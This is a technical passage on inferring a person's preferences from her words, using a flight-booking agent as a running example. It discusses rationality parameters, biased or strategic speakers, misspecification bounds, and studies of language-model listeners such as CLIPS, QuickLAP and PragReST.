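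| Messages so far | Agent assumes β = 1 | Agent assumes β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| JetBlue, cheap | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| JetBlue, cheap, cheap | 0.40 | 0.02 |

She has to ask for "the cheap one" three times with β at 1, and eight times with β at 3, before the agent assigns a higher probability to (0, 2) than to (1, 1).

Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. If she speaks with a β of 3 and the agent assumes 1, it gives (2, 0) a probability of 0.59 after the first message instead of 0.67. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds and advise designers who can't estimate β well to choose a low value. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed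 β grows.

They also claim, wrongly, that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function is always among those that best explain her choice, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which differs between reward functions. For example, if a traveller with weights (1, 0) always says "the JetBlue one", weights of (2, 0) explain her choice better. A weaker claim is true and is enough to explain the asymmetry. If she picks the best of n options, the formula gives her choice a probability of at least 1/n under her true weights, whatever β is, but there is no such lower bound if she picks a worse option.

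Ghosal and colleagues also estimated β from calibration tasks, in which simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When people were very noisy, the robot with the fitted β learned much better than one that assumed β was 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. In a study with seven real users, fitting β helped when they demonstrated routes with slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost without error.

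A designer could calibrate a booking agent in this way by asking the traveller to request flights for an invented customer whose preferences the agent knows. But the traveller might choose her words differently when booking for herself.

The value of β mattered little in the mushroom experiment, but each tourist heard only one utterance. An agent that books for the same traveller for years hears many, so a wrong β has more opportunity to make it certain of something false about the traveller's preferences.

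### When the errors have a pattern

β describes random errors. People also make systematic ones, such as caring too much about what happens soon. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three such biases, fitting β improved inference for short-sighted people and for people who judged an experience by its most intense moment. It did not help with people who were too optimistic about their luck. Even where it helped, there was often a large gap between this robot and one that knew the exact bias.

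*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from her. The paper simulated several biases in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. In some cases, a robot that assumed random noise ended up with a lower log probability on the true reward function than it had before observing the person. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

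They also found that a biased person can be more informative than a perfectly rational one if the robot knows her bias. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake when she cared a lot about speed, which revealed her preference.

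The same is true of phrases. A traveller with weights (2, 1) who never errs always says "the JetBlue one", and so does a traveller with weights (2, 0). If both speak with a β of 1, the first says "the cheap one" 27 percent of the time and the second 12 percent, so over many bookings the agent can tell them apart. But this works only if their lapses follow the formula. If the first traveller says "JetBlue" out of habit, the agent will conclude that she doesn't care about price.

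### Words with two meanings

Suppose a traveller asks for "the early one" because she wants to arrive early, but the agent takes the phrase to mean early departure. The agent assigns equal probability to two weightings, one with a weight of 2 on early departure and the other with a weight of 2 on early arrival. She could also have said "the cheap one", but low price has a weight of 0 in both. With β at 1, the agent calculates that she would say "the early one" with probability 0.88 if she cared about departure and 0.50 if she cared about arrival. After hearing the phrase, the agent lowers the probability of her true preference from 0.50 to 0.36.

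The agent could instead treat the meaning as uncertain. If it gives departure a probability of 0.7 and arrival 0.3, its probability for her true preference falls only to 0.44. But repetition won't correct the remaining error. As she keeps saying "the early one", the agent's probability that she cares about departure rises towards 0.70, because each message fits both interpretations equally well and the agent can't tell from her words alone which is right.

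This is an instance of a more general problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann. These apply to programs that learn both a person's reward function and her way of behaving from the same data. If such a program favours explanations that are simple overall, some of those explanations will always be badly wrong. The agent needs another kind of evidence, such as seeing her click on a flight that leaves late and arrives early.

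The base listener in Lin and colleagues' flight model sometimes makes misreadings of this sort and picks the wrong flight. The naming part of the model then treats that flight as the customer's favourite, so a confident misreading counts as evidence against her true weights. If the base listener gives the wrong flight a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.05, then, other things being equal, the naming part favours weights that make the wrong flight her favourite over weights that make the right one her favourite by 18 to 1.

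### Polite and strategic speakers

The models so far assume that the speaker wants the listener to act in her interest. A polite speaker may also want to spare someone's feelings, and an agent that misjudges how often people do this can mistake a mild complaint for praise. Suppose an agent asks a traveller about her last flight, which she is equally likely to have liked or disliked. People who liked the flight say "great" 80 percent of the time and "fine" 20 percent. The agent assumes that people who disliked it say "bad" 90 percent of the time and "fine" 10 percent. When she says "fine", the agent concludes that she liked the flight with probability 0.67. If people who disliked the flight actually say "fine" 60 percent of the time, the correct probability is 0.25.

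Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended the Rational Speech Acts speaker to cover polite remarks. Their speaker gives separate weights to being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing both kind and informative. When these goals conflict, an indirect remark such as "it wasn't terrible" can be the best compromise. A listener that inverts this model can recover the criticism, but it has to know or infer how much kindness matters to the speaker. People may be less polite to a booking program than to a friend who has just read them a poem, so an agent can't simply reuse weights estimated from conversations between people.

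A strategic speaker wants the listener to believe something false. Suppose some travellers expect the site to charge more for whatever they want, so they name the feature they care about less. If a quarter of travellers do this, the correct posterior for (2, 0) after "the JetBlue one" is 0.46. If half do, it is 0.33, and the phrase carries no information. If more than half do, the phrase is evidence that the traveller prefers cheap flights. An agent that assumes sincerity computes 0.59 in every case.

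Speakers may also exaggerate at each other's expense. Suppose an agent books one flight for two colleagues by adding the weights they state. One values JetBlue at 1, and the other values cheapness at 2. The first can get the JetBlue flight by claiming that it is worth 3 to her, although the pair would have been better off by 1 with the cheap flight. A model of a helpful speaker can account for the mushroom guide who said "spotted is +2", because she exaggerated to help her listener, but it can't account for a speaker who exaggerates to get her own way. Milli and Dragan's ranking of literal and pedagogic robots doesn't help either, because it assumes that the person and the machine share a payoff.

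### How much harm can a small error do?

No model of a speaker will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct weights. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one about a learner that picks the single reward function under which the data are most probable. In both results, the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people do and what the model predicts.

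The discouraging result applies to choices on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any model and any set of observed choices, Hong and colleagues construct a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true weights are so far from the learner's estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. They do this by adding a narrow spike of probability around each choice the learner observed. The spikes are so thin that they hardly affect the divergence between the person and the model, but they completely change which reward function best explains the observations.

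Only bad luck or an adversary would put the spikes in exactly those places, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to a short list of phrases. Free-form language may be closer to the continuous case, because almost every full sentence is rare. Suppose travellers who hate Delta produce a particular sentence once in 1,000 messages, and the model predicts once in 100,000. The divergence is only about 0.004, but when the sentence appears, the listener underestimates the evidence that the speaker hates Delta by a factor of 100.

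The encouraging result limits the expected squared error in the weights:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

It requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards as the weights change, both for real people and for the model. The smallest curvature is c. Roughly, each choice must be likely in one range of weights and become steadily less likely on either side.

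The JetBlue example shows when the bound is useful. The speaker's choice of phrase depends only on the difference between her two weights, which is between −2 and 2. Suppose the true difference is 2, the true β is 1, and the agent has unlimited data.

| β the agent assumes | Its estimate of the difference | Squared error | Upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.82 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
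| 3 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 32 |

The bound is close to the actual result for the small error but uninformative for the large one, because the squared error can never exceed 16 anyway. The agent also has to estimate only the difference between the two weights, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change what the speaker says. If it tried to estimate both weights, c would be zero.

The curvature condition can fail for ordinary speech. People may not mention something because they don't care about it or because, like the traveller flying to a wedding, they take it for granted. Silence is then likely when a preference is weak or strong and less likely when it is in between, which the condition rules out. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample in a small grid, where going up is the best move when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

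Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In one test, they trained a program to imitate ten people's play and treated it as the true human. They then moved the learner's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. This is reassuring, but it covers only one way of improving a model. They conclude that refining a model will steadily improve the inferred rewards, which is more than their theorem shows. A better model lowers the upper limit on the error, but the error can still rise while staying under that limit, as it did in Milli and Dragan's example, where a model that made better predictions was worse at inferring the reward.

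### Recent theory on comparisons

Most newer theory concerns comparisons between two options. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference in reward between the two. Peng and colleagues used this formula for pairs of mushrooms.

Noise that follows this model seems manageable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, in which the formula's own randomness reversed about a third of the answers. The reward models still improved with more data roughly as the theory predicted, though the fit was slightly worse. The researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to see the trend clearly when answers are noisy.

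Errors that always point the same way don't average out like this. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses feedback that is misleading in only some situations. It shows that a learner with a limited number of questions can't reliably distinguish two possible worlds that differ only in those situations, so it must sometimes choose badly. The difficulty depends on how common the situations are, how biased the feedback is, and how much the two worlds differ. A booking agent would face this problem if a traveller asked for "the cheap one" on work trips only because her employer insisted on it. The agent could learn what she wants on those trips if it knew which ones they were and had other evidence about them.

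*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that any departure from the Bradley–Terry model, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed to learn about n items from roughly n log n to roughly n². The second figure is also divided by the square of the departure, so it grows as the departure shrinks. This suggests that it counts the comparisons needed to learn the departure itself, which a designer may not need to learn if it is tiny. The paper says that the result doesn't make preference learning useless.

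People can also depart from the model in ways that more comparisons won't fix. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, gives two examples. One person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, if different features decide each comparison. And when several people with different tastes supply the answers, the learner can't identify their separate tastes from pairwise comparisons and needs rankings of at least three options. An agent that serves a family through one account could likewise treat their messages as one person's and infer average travel preferences that no one in the family has.

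Mistaken beliefs about the situation can be less harmful if the learner allows for them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that sees only part of its environment. With suitable tuning, the bias in its theoretical bound shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter.

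### What the remedies cost

The agent can treat the doubtful assumption as one more unknown. If it assigns a 50% chance that the traveller couldn't see the prices, "the JetBlue one" moves the three weightings to 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. This protects a traveller who cares about price but couldn't see it, but the agent learns more slowly from everyone who did see the prices. It also requires more computation, since allowing for six horizons, three values of β and two sets of alternatives turns the mushroom listener's 15,625 sets of weights into 562,500 combinations. The agent still can't separate some unknowns however much the traveller says, such as her preference and her meaning when she asks for "the early one".

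Another option is to learn the speaker model from data. According to Skalse and Abate, researchers who tried to learn people's biases and rewards in two separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties. Data from people whose preferences are known, as in the flight game, helps, but it is expensive to collect, and people who are assigned preferences may not speak as they normally do. Chan and colleagues' results suggest a cheaper compromise of identifying the kind of error people make and accepting a rough estimate of its size.

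Asking a question is often better than refining the model. In the flight game, ignoring later rounds, asking for another message increased the expected score whenever it raised the chance of a correct guess by more than 16 percentage points.

An overconfident agent will ask too rarely. Suppose the price-blind traveller must next choose between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap flight on another airline that are otherwise identical. Learning her exact weights before booking is worth 0.67 by the rule that Dong and colleagues use, but an agent that assumes she saw the prices estimates only 0.16. If the time and annoyance of a question amount to a loss of 0.3 for her, the agent should ask but won't. A designer could make the agent ask occasionally even when its estimate doesn't justify a question, and check whether it mispredicts the answers more often than its confidence implies.

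The agent can also stop drawing inferences when its model seems to be wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on some safe behaviour if a person does something its model treats as impossible. With free-form language, the agent would fall back constantly, because any practical list of alternatives omits most of what people type. This check would also miss the price-blind traveller, whose request looks normal.

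Falling back on literal meaning can also make inference worse, depending on the kind of utterance. In the mushroom experiment, it did much worse than pragmatic inference on instructions but slightly better on descriptions. It doesn't help with an ambiguous word or an insincere remark, since the agent would still take "early" in the wrong sense and "fine" at face value. In those cases, the agent is safer booking the flight she asked for and leaving its beliefs about her preferences unchanged.

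## Can large language models act as pragmatic listeners for preferences?

Lin and colleagues had to train their flight listener on a small set of messages to model how people talk about flights. A large language model has already learned a lot about this from ordinary text. A designer can use the language model for one step of an explicit Bayesian listener, such as estimating how likely someone with given preferences is to use certain words. The designer can also skip the explicit calculation and have the language model interpret the person by itself.

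### Scoring a sentence with a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence. If the text before the sentence describes a speaker and what she wants, this probability can serve as the speaker model in Bayes' rule.

For example, a booking agent could write three descriptions of a traveller: one who cares only about flying JetBlue, one only about price, and one equally about both. After each description, it would look up the probability of her request, "the JetBlue one". If the three probabilities were 0.020, 0.002 and 0.008, and the three kinds of traveller were equally common, the posteriors would be 0.67, 0.07 and 0.27. The probabilities are small because she could have said thousands of other things, but only their ratios affect the posteriors.

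This method doesn't need a list of alternatives. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible sentences, so the probability of what the traveller said already depends on what else she could have said. However, that probability reflects how a text like the prompt would usually continue, which may differ from how she would talk to a booking agent.

### Inferring a goal that takes several steps

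*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that uses a language model in this way. In one test, a person and a robot move around a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. The person wants one of four gems, and the robot doesn't know which. If she says "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are three red keys, the robot has to work out which one would help her.

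CLIPS assumes that she has a plan for both of them and expects the robot to do its part. For each possible goal g, it computes such a joint plan π, in which actions that lead to the goal at lower cost are more probable. The rationality parameter β sets how much more probable they are. The modelled speaker then chooses her words in three steps:

1. She looks at the next few actions in the plan and keeps those worth mentioning, such as picking up a key.
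2. She picks a few of these at random and combines them into a command c in a simple formal language.
3. A language model turns the command into English. Its prompt contains examples of commands paired with sentences, so the program can look up the probability of the sentence she actually used.

Different commands could lie behind the same sentence, so the program adds up their contributions:

P(u | π, s) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π, s), summing over commands c

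Here s is the current state of the grid. The robot's beliefs about her goal and plan are then

P(g, π | what it has seen) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(her action | π, s) × P(u | π, s)

The product runs over all time steps so far, and the last factor applies only when she speaks. The robot's own actions do not count as evidence. If they did, a robot that had been standing still might conclude that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

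Finally, the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost to her under these beliefs, so it can help sensibly while still unsure what she wants. In one problem with two red doors, she asks it to unlock a red door, and it unlocks the one that leads to two of the gems she might want.

The modelled speaker is less strategic than the mushroom guide because she picks which action to mention at random, without considering which remark would help most. The robot can still learn a little from what she leaves out. If she names one action, the probability that she would pick it is 1/2 under a plan with two actions worth mentioning, but only 1/4 under a plan with four. Her remark is therefore evidence for the plan with fewer such actions.

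Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the grid and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the robot has to infer that she wants three of each. The researchers used two older OpenAI language models, curie and davinci-002, which had the advantage of spreading their probabilities widely.

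The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only her actions, with a literal listener, and with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The literal listener used a language model to match her words to commands the robot could carry out, without accounting for her goal. GPT-4V received the rules and the final frame of each grid animation. The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the grid problems. In the table, "correct help" is the share of the forms of help a listener chose that were right.

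| Listener | Probability of true goal, grid | Correct help, grid | Probability of true goal, household | Correct help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal (better version) | n/a | 0.65 | n/a | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | n/a | n/a |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | n/a | n/a |

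In the grid, much of the gain came from inferring which plan would have led to the person's words. The words-only version did this without seeing the person's actions, and it chose the right help far more reliably than the literal listener. In the household, it was no more precise than the literal listener, although it missed fewer of the right options. A request for "the forks and knives" doesn't specify how many are needed, which can be inferred only from the plates.

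GPT-4V scored little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four gems. But this is weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-4V saw one frame while people watched the whole animation, and much stronger models have since appeared. Older models were good enough for CLIPS, which seems more informative. They only had to judge how people phrase commands, while a separate planner worked out the routes.

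CLIPS infers goals rather than reward weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the method could also account for uncertainty about which actions a person would rather avoid, but they test it only on inferring the person's current goal. CLIPS considers every goal, plan and command in turn, which becomes impractical when there are many of them. Because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, the results don't show how well the speaker model fits what people would say unprompted.

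### Combining comments with corrections

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers reward weights when a person corrects a robot or a semi-autonomous car by hand and comments at the same time. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may also leave her lane, and the correction alone doesn't show which of these she wanted. If she also says "Stay away from the cones", the system can tell that she wanted to avoid the cone.

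A language model reads the comment, together with a description of the scene and the effect of the correction. It then produces three things for each feature: whether the comment concerns it, how much its weight should change, and how confident the model is in that change. The update rule, slightly rearranged, is

change in wᵢ = (σᵢ² × Δᵢ + μᵢ) / (σᵢ² / vᵢ + 1)

Δᵢ is how much the correction changed feature i, and μᵢ is the change in weight that the language model inferred from the comment. σᵢ² is the uncertainty about μᵢ, which is large when the language model's reported confidence is low. vᵢ controls how much the weight can change, and is large for features the comment concerns and very small for the others. When σᵢ² is near zero, the weight changes by μᵢ, so the update follows the comment. When σᵢ² is very large, the weight changes by vᵢ × Δᵢ, so the update follows the correction.

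Suppose the correction raises the feature "distance from cones" by 0.5 and lowers "keeping in lane" by 0.5. Let vᵢ be 1 for features the comment concerns and 0.01 for the others. After "stay away from the cones", the language model proposes a change of 1 for cones with high confidence (σᵢ² = 0.1) and no change for the lane with low confidence (σᵢ² = 10). After "be careful", it treats both features as relevant and proposes a change of 0.3 for cones and no change for the lane, both with low confidence.

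| What the driver says | Change in weight on distance from cones | Change in weight on keeping in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correction only) | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| "Stay away from the cones" | +0.95 | −0.005 |
| "Be careful" | +0.48 | −0.45 |

The specific comment prevents the system from concluding that she dislikes staying in her lane. The vague comment hardly helps, so the system infers about the same preferences as it would from the correction alone.

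The rule also treats omissions more cautiously than Peng and colleagues' swaps, which pull the weights of unmentioned features towards zero. The rule leaves those weights roughly unchanged. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that a driver who says "slow down near schools" accepts the car's lane and route for now.

This system isn't a pragmatic listener in the sense used so far, because it has no model of how the driver chooses among utterances. Abi Nader and colleagues consider it infeasible to specify the probability of a free-form comment given a person's preferences. Instead, the language model interprets the comment, and the Bayesian formula only sets how much weight that interpretation gets. The system may also count the correction twice, because the language model receives it before proposing μᵢ, and the formula then adds it again as if μᵢ came from the comment alone.

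The researchers compared QuickLAP with a system that learned only from corrections and one that applied corrections only to the features mentioned. They also tested a comments-only version, whose language model still received the correction but whose update did not use it. They measured the squared error in the normalised weights, which captures errors in the relative sizes of the preferences but not in their overall strength.

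In a simulated robot-arm task, the error was 0.102 with corrections only, 0.100 with corrections limited to the features mentioned, 0.043 with comments only and 0.044 with QuickLAP. Knowing which features mattered therefore helped little without an estimate of how the weights should change. On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's error was 0.076, compared with 0.594 for corrections only and 0.303 for the limited corrections. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 70 percent across the arm and driving tasks, but the reduction in the arm task was only about 56 percent.

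In these simulations, comments alone did about as well as comments and corrections together. The same was true when 12 expert users corrected a real robot arm. But when 15 non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel, QuickLAP had significantly lower error than the comments-only version (p = 0.015) and the corrections-only version (p = 0.040).

Abi Nader and colleagues attribute this to how people spoke. The simulated comments mostly concerned features of the reward function, as in "avoid the obstacle", whereas non-experts often gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which don't identify the feature that makes the right lane better. This is direct evidence about how well a language model turns phrasing into reward weights, and it suggests that the model is less reliable when people give instructions. As in the earlier experiments, though, people were teaching behaviour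 that the researchers had shown them, not their own preferences.

The system also depends on the language model reporting its confidence accurately, which the researchers assumed but did not formally test. If the model were confident but wrong about a comment, the formula would give little weight to the correction that could have exposed the mistake.

### How well do language models understand hints?

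*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game to test whether a language model, interpreting people by itself, accounts for why they chose their words. A speaker sees a pair of opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and a target number between them. She gives a short clue, and a listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 between hot and cold, one person wrote "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.

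The researchers built 100 such problems and recruited 708 people to write clues and guess. They tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families as well as DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. As listeners, the largest models were about as accurate as people, and the best model in each family generally had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. However, the models were overconfident, with guesses much more concentrated than people's.

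The researchers then added the Rational Speech Acts calculation. The language model served as the literal listener and generated alternative clues, one for each value on the scale. The addition did not significantly improve the models' accuracy as listeners.

One explanation in the paper is that the models were already too confident for the calculation to change much. Suppose only 70 and 80 are possible, and the speaker could have used another clue, from which a literal listener would assign 70 a probability of 0.9. If a literal listener assigns 70 a probability of 0.60 from the actual clue, comparing the two clues lowers it to 0.33, because a speaker who meant 70 would probably have used the other clue. If the literal probability is 0.999, the comparison lowers it only to 0.98.

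Another explanation is that the models already make such comparisons. Their step-by-step reasoning often included other clues the speaker could have given. Poor alternatives seem a less likely cause, since the quality of the alternatives made little difference.

Explicit inference did help when the models were the speakers. The program sampled 32 candidate clues and favoured those from which a language-model listener would recover the target:

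P(u | target) ∝ P_speaker(u | target) × P_listener(target | u)

The table shows the average distance between the guess and the target, so lower is better.

| Who wrote the clues | Qwen3 32B guessing | People guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| The same, with explicit inference | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning step by step | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| The same, with explicit inference | 6.8 | 11.6 |
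| People | 9.9 | 9.0 |

Explicit inference improved the clues for both Qwen3 and human listeners, but much more for Qwen3. Qwen3's best clues were better than human clues when Qwen3 was guessing but worse than them when people were, because the program had found clues that suited a language model's associations.

This matters for systems like CLIPS, which use a language model to predict what people would say. A listener that inverts such a model may work well when a similar model generates the utterances but less well when people do. Simulated users based on language models could therefore make a preference learner look better than it is.

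### Training a model to consider what a speaker didn't say

*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach language models to compare what a speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else. The model first invents short scenes, each with a question and an intended answer, and discards the half it rates lowest. It then answers the remaining questions with a prompt that tells it to consider alternative utterances. The researchers next train the model to produce the same kind of reasoning without the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the original model judges correct.

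PragReST trains the model to make a comparison in words similar to the one in the Rational Speech Acts equations, without running the equations. To check whether the comparison mattered, Park and colleagues trained another version in the same way, but with a prompt that asked for reasoning about implied meaning and didn't mention alternatives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks. PragMega covers several kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig tests whether the model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, and MetoQA tests whether it can tell what a word refers to when the word stands for something associated with it.

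| Version | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| Trained without comparing alternatives | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| PragReST | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.2 |

More than half of the average gain came from training on self-generated examples, and the other 2.5 points came from the comparison with alternatives. The second contribution is less certain, because the improvement on PragMega from the original model to PragReST is only seven questions out of about 170, and Park and colleagues report only one run of the version without alternatives. They repeated the PragReST training three times, with similar results. The full method also improved Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B by an average of 5.3 to 6.7 points.

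Across the Qwen3 models' wrong answers on PragMega, failures to see the speaker's point fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but conclusions that the context didn't support did not become less common. These unsupported conclusions matter for preference learning because a booking agent trained this way might treat a single request for an aisle seat as a lasting preference.

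A year earlier, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B) on written explanations of indirect replies, such as answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" to mean yes. This raised accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with training on the yes-or-no labels alone.

How widely this benefit extends is uncertain. Sravanthi and colleagues report a 16 percent improvement on kinds of implied meaning that the training did not cover, but the comparison is again with models trained on labels. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a version of the method. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 82.8 percent on Ludwig, which the training data had drawn on, but fell from 73.4 to 69.8 percent on PragMega.

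### Understanding a reply is not the same as knowing a preference

Suppose an agent offers a 35-minute connection, and the traveller replies, "Do you think I can run that fast?" A language model that correctly interprets this as a refusal would get full marks on a benchmark such as Ludwig. But the reply doesn't show whether she would pay $20 or $200 for a longer connection, or whether she would mind the short one if she had no luggage. The agent needs both pieces of information when it chooses her next flight.

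A benchmark question usually has one correct answer, but a single remark leaves most of the weights in a reward function uncertain. The listener must represent that uncertainty and carry it over to later choices, so that further messages can correct a wrong first impression. The overconfidence seen in the Wavelength game would be a greater problem when inferring preferences, because an overconfident agent asks too few questions.

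The flight task that Qiu used to train language models suggests that they have trouble tracking a person's preferences. Before this training, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant only about as often as it would by chance. The task involved learning from choices rather than wording, but a model that can't combine several choices into one consistent set of preferences may have similar trouble with several remarks.

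### Asking instead of guessing

Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, built a system that translates English questions into SQL, the language many databases use, and asks users what they mean. Such questions are often ambiguous. In an existing collection of 2,459 conversations between users and SQL experts, 31.9 percent contained a request that needed clarification.

The system first has a language model write about 50 possible queries for the user's question, runs them all, and groups those that return similar results. It then looks for a feature that separates the groups, such as whether the query uses a particular column, and asks the user whether she wants it. It chooses the question Z with the highest expected information gain:

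gain(Z) = H(now) − Σ P(answer v) × H(after answer v), summing over the possible answers

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a traveller asks for "the early one", and the agent gives a probability of 0.50 to early departure, 0.25 to early arrival and 0.25 to the earliest date. The entropy is 1.5 bits. Asking whether she means the departure time would reduce it by 1 bit on average, compared with 0.81 bits for asking whether she means the date, so the agent should ask about departure first.

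Chan and colleagues tested the method on AMBROSIA, a set of deliberately ambiguous database questions, using GPT-4o to write the queries. A simulated user answered the system's questions according to one intended meaning. Within three to five questions, the system often narrowed the candidates to queries that returned the same result. Choosing questions at random, or by information gain without first grouping the queries, could take many more.

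Twelve people with some knowledge of SQL then used the system on five tasks. They completed 84.4 percent of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. Several said they hadn't realised their question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. But in at least one task, seven of the twelve couldn't find their original interpretation and found another that satisfied them instead. The initial 50 candidates were fixed, so the system couldn't offer a query the language model hadn't written. One participant repeatedly wanted to see every column of a table, but the candidates rarely included that option. A booking agent that asks multiple-choice questions has the same weakness if the traveller's concern isn't among the choices.

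Five participants found a query they thought more useful than the one they had intended. This helps someone searching a database, but it complicates learning from the answers. If a traveller changes her mind after seeing the options, her final choice is good evidence of what she wants now but poor evidence of what she meant by her first message.

PleaSQLarify resolves one query at a time and does not try to learn lasting preferences, which can call for different questions. If a traveler asks for "the early one" and the flight that leaves first also arrives first, both readings lead to the same booking, so a system that groups readings by their results would not need to ask which she meant. But if the agent will book for her again, it could be worth asking now whether she cares about departure or arrival, or the question could wait until the two readings lead to different flights.
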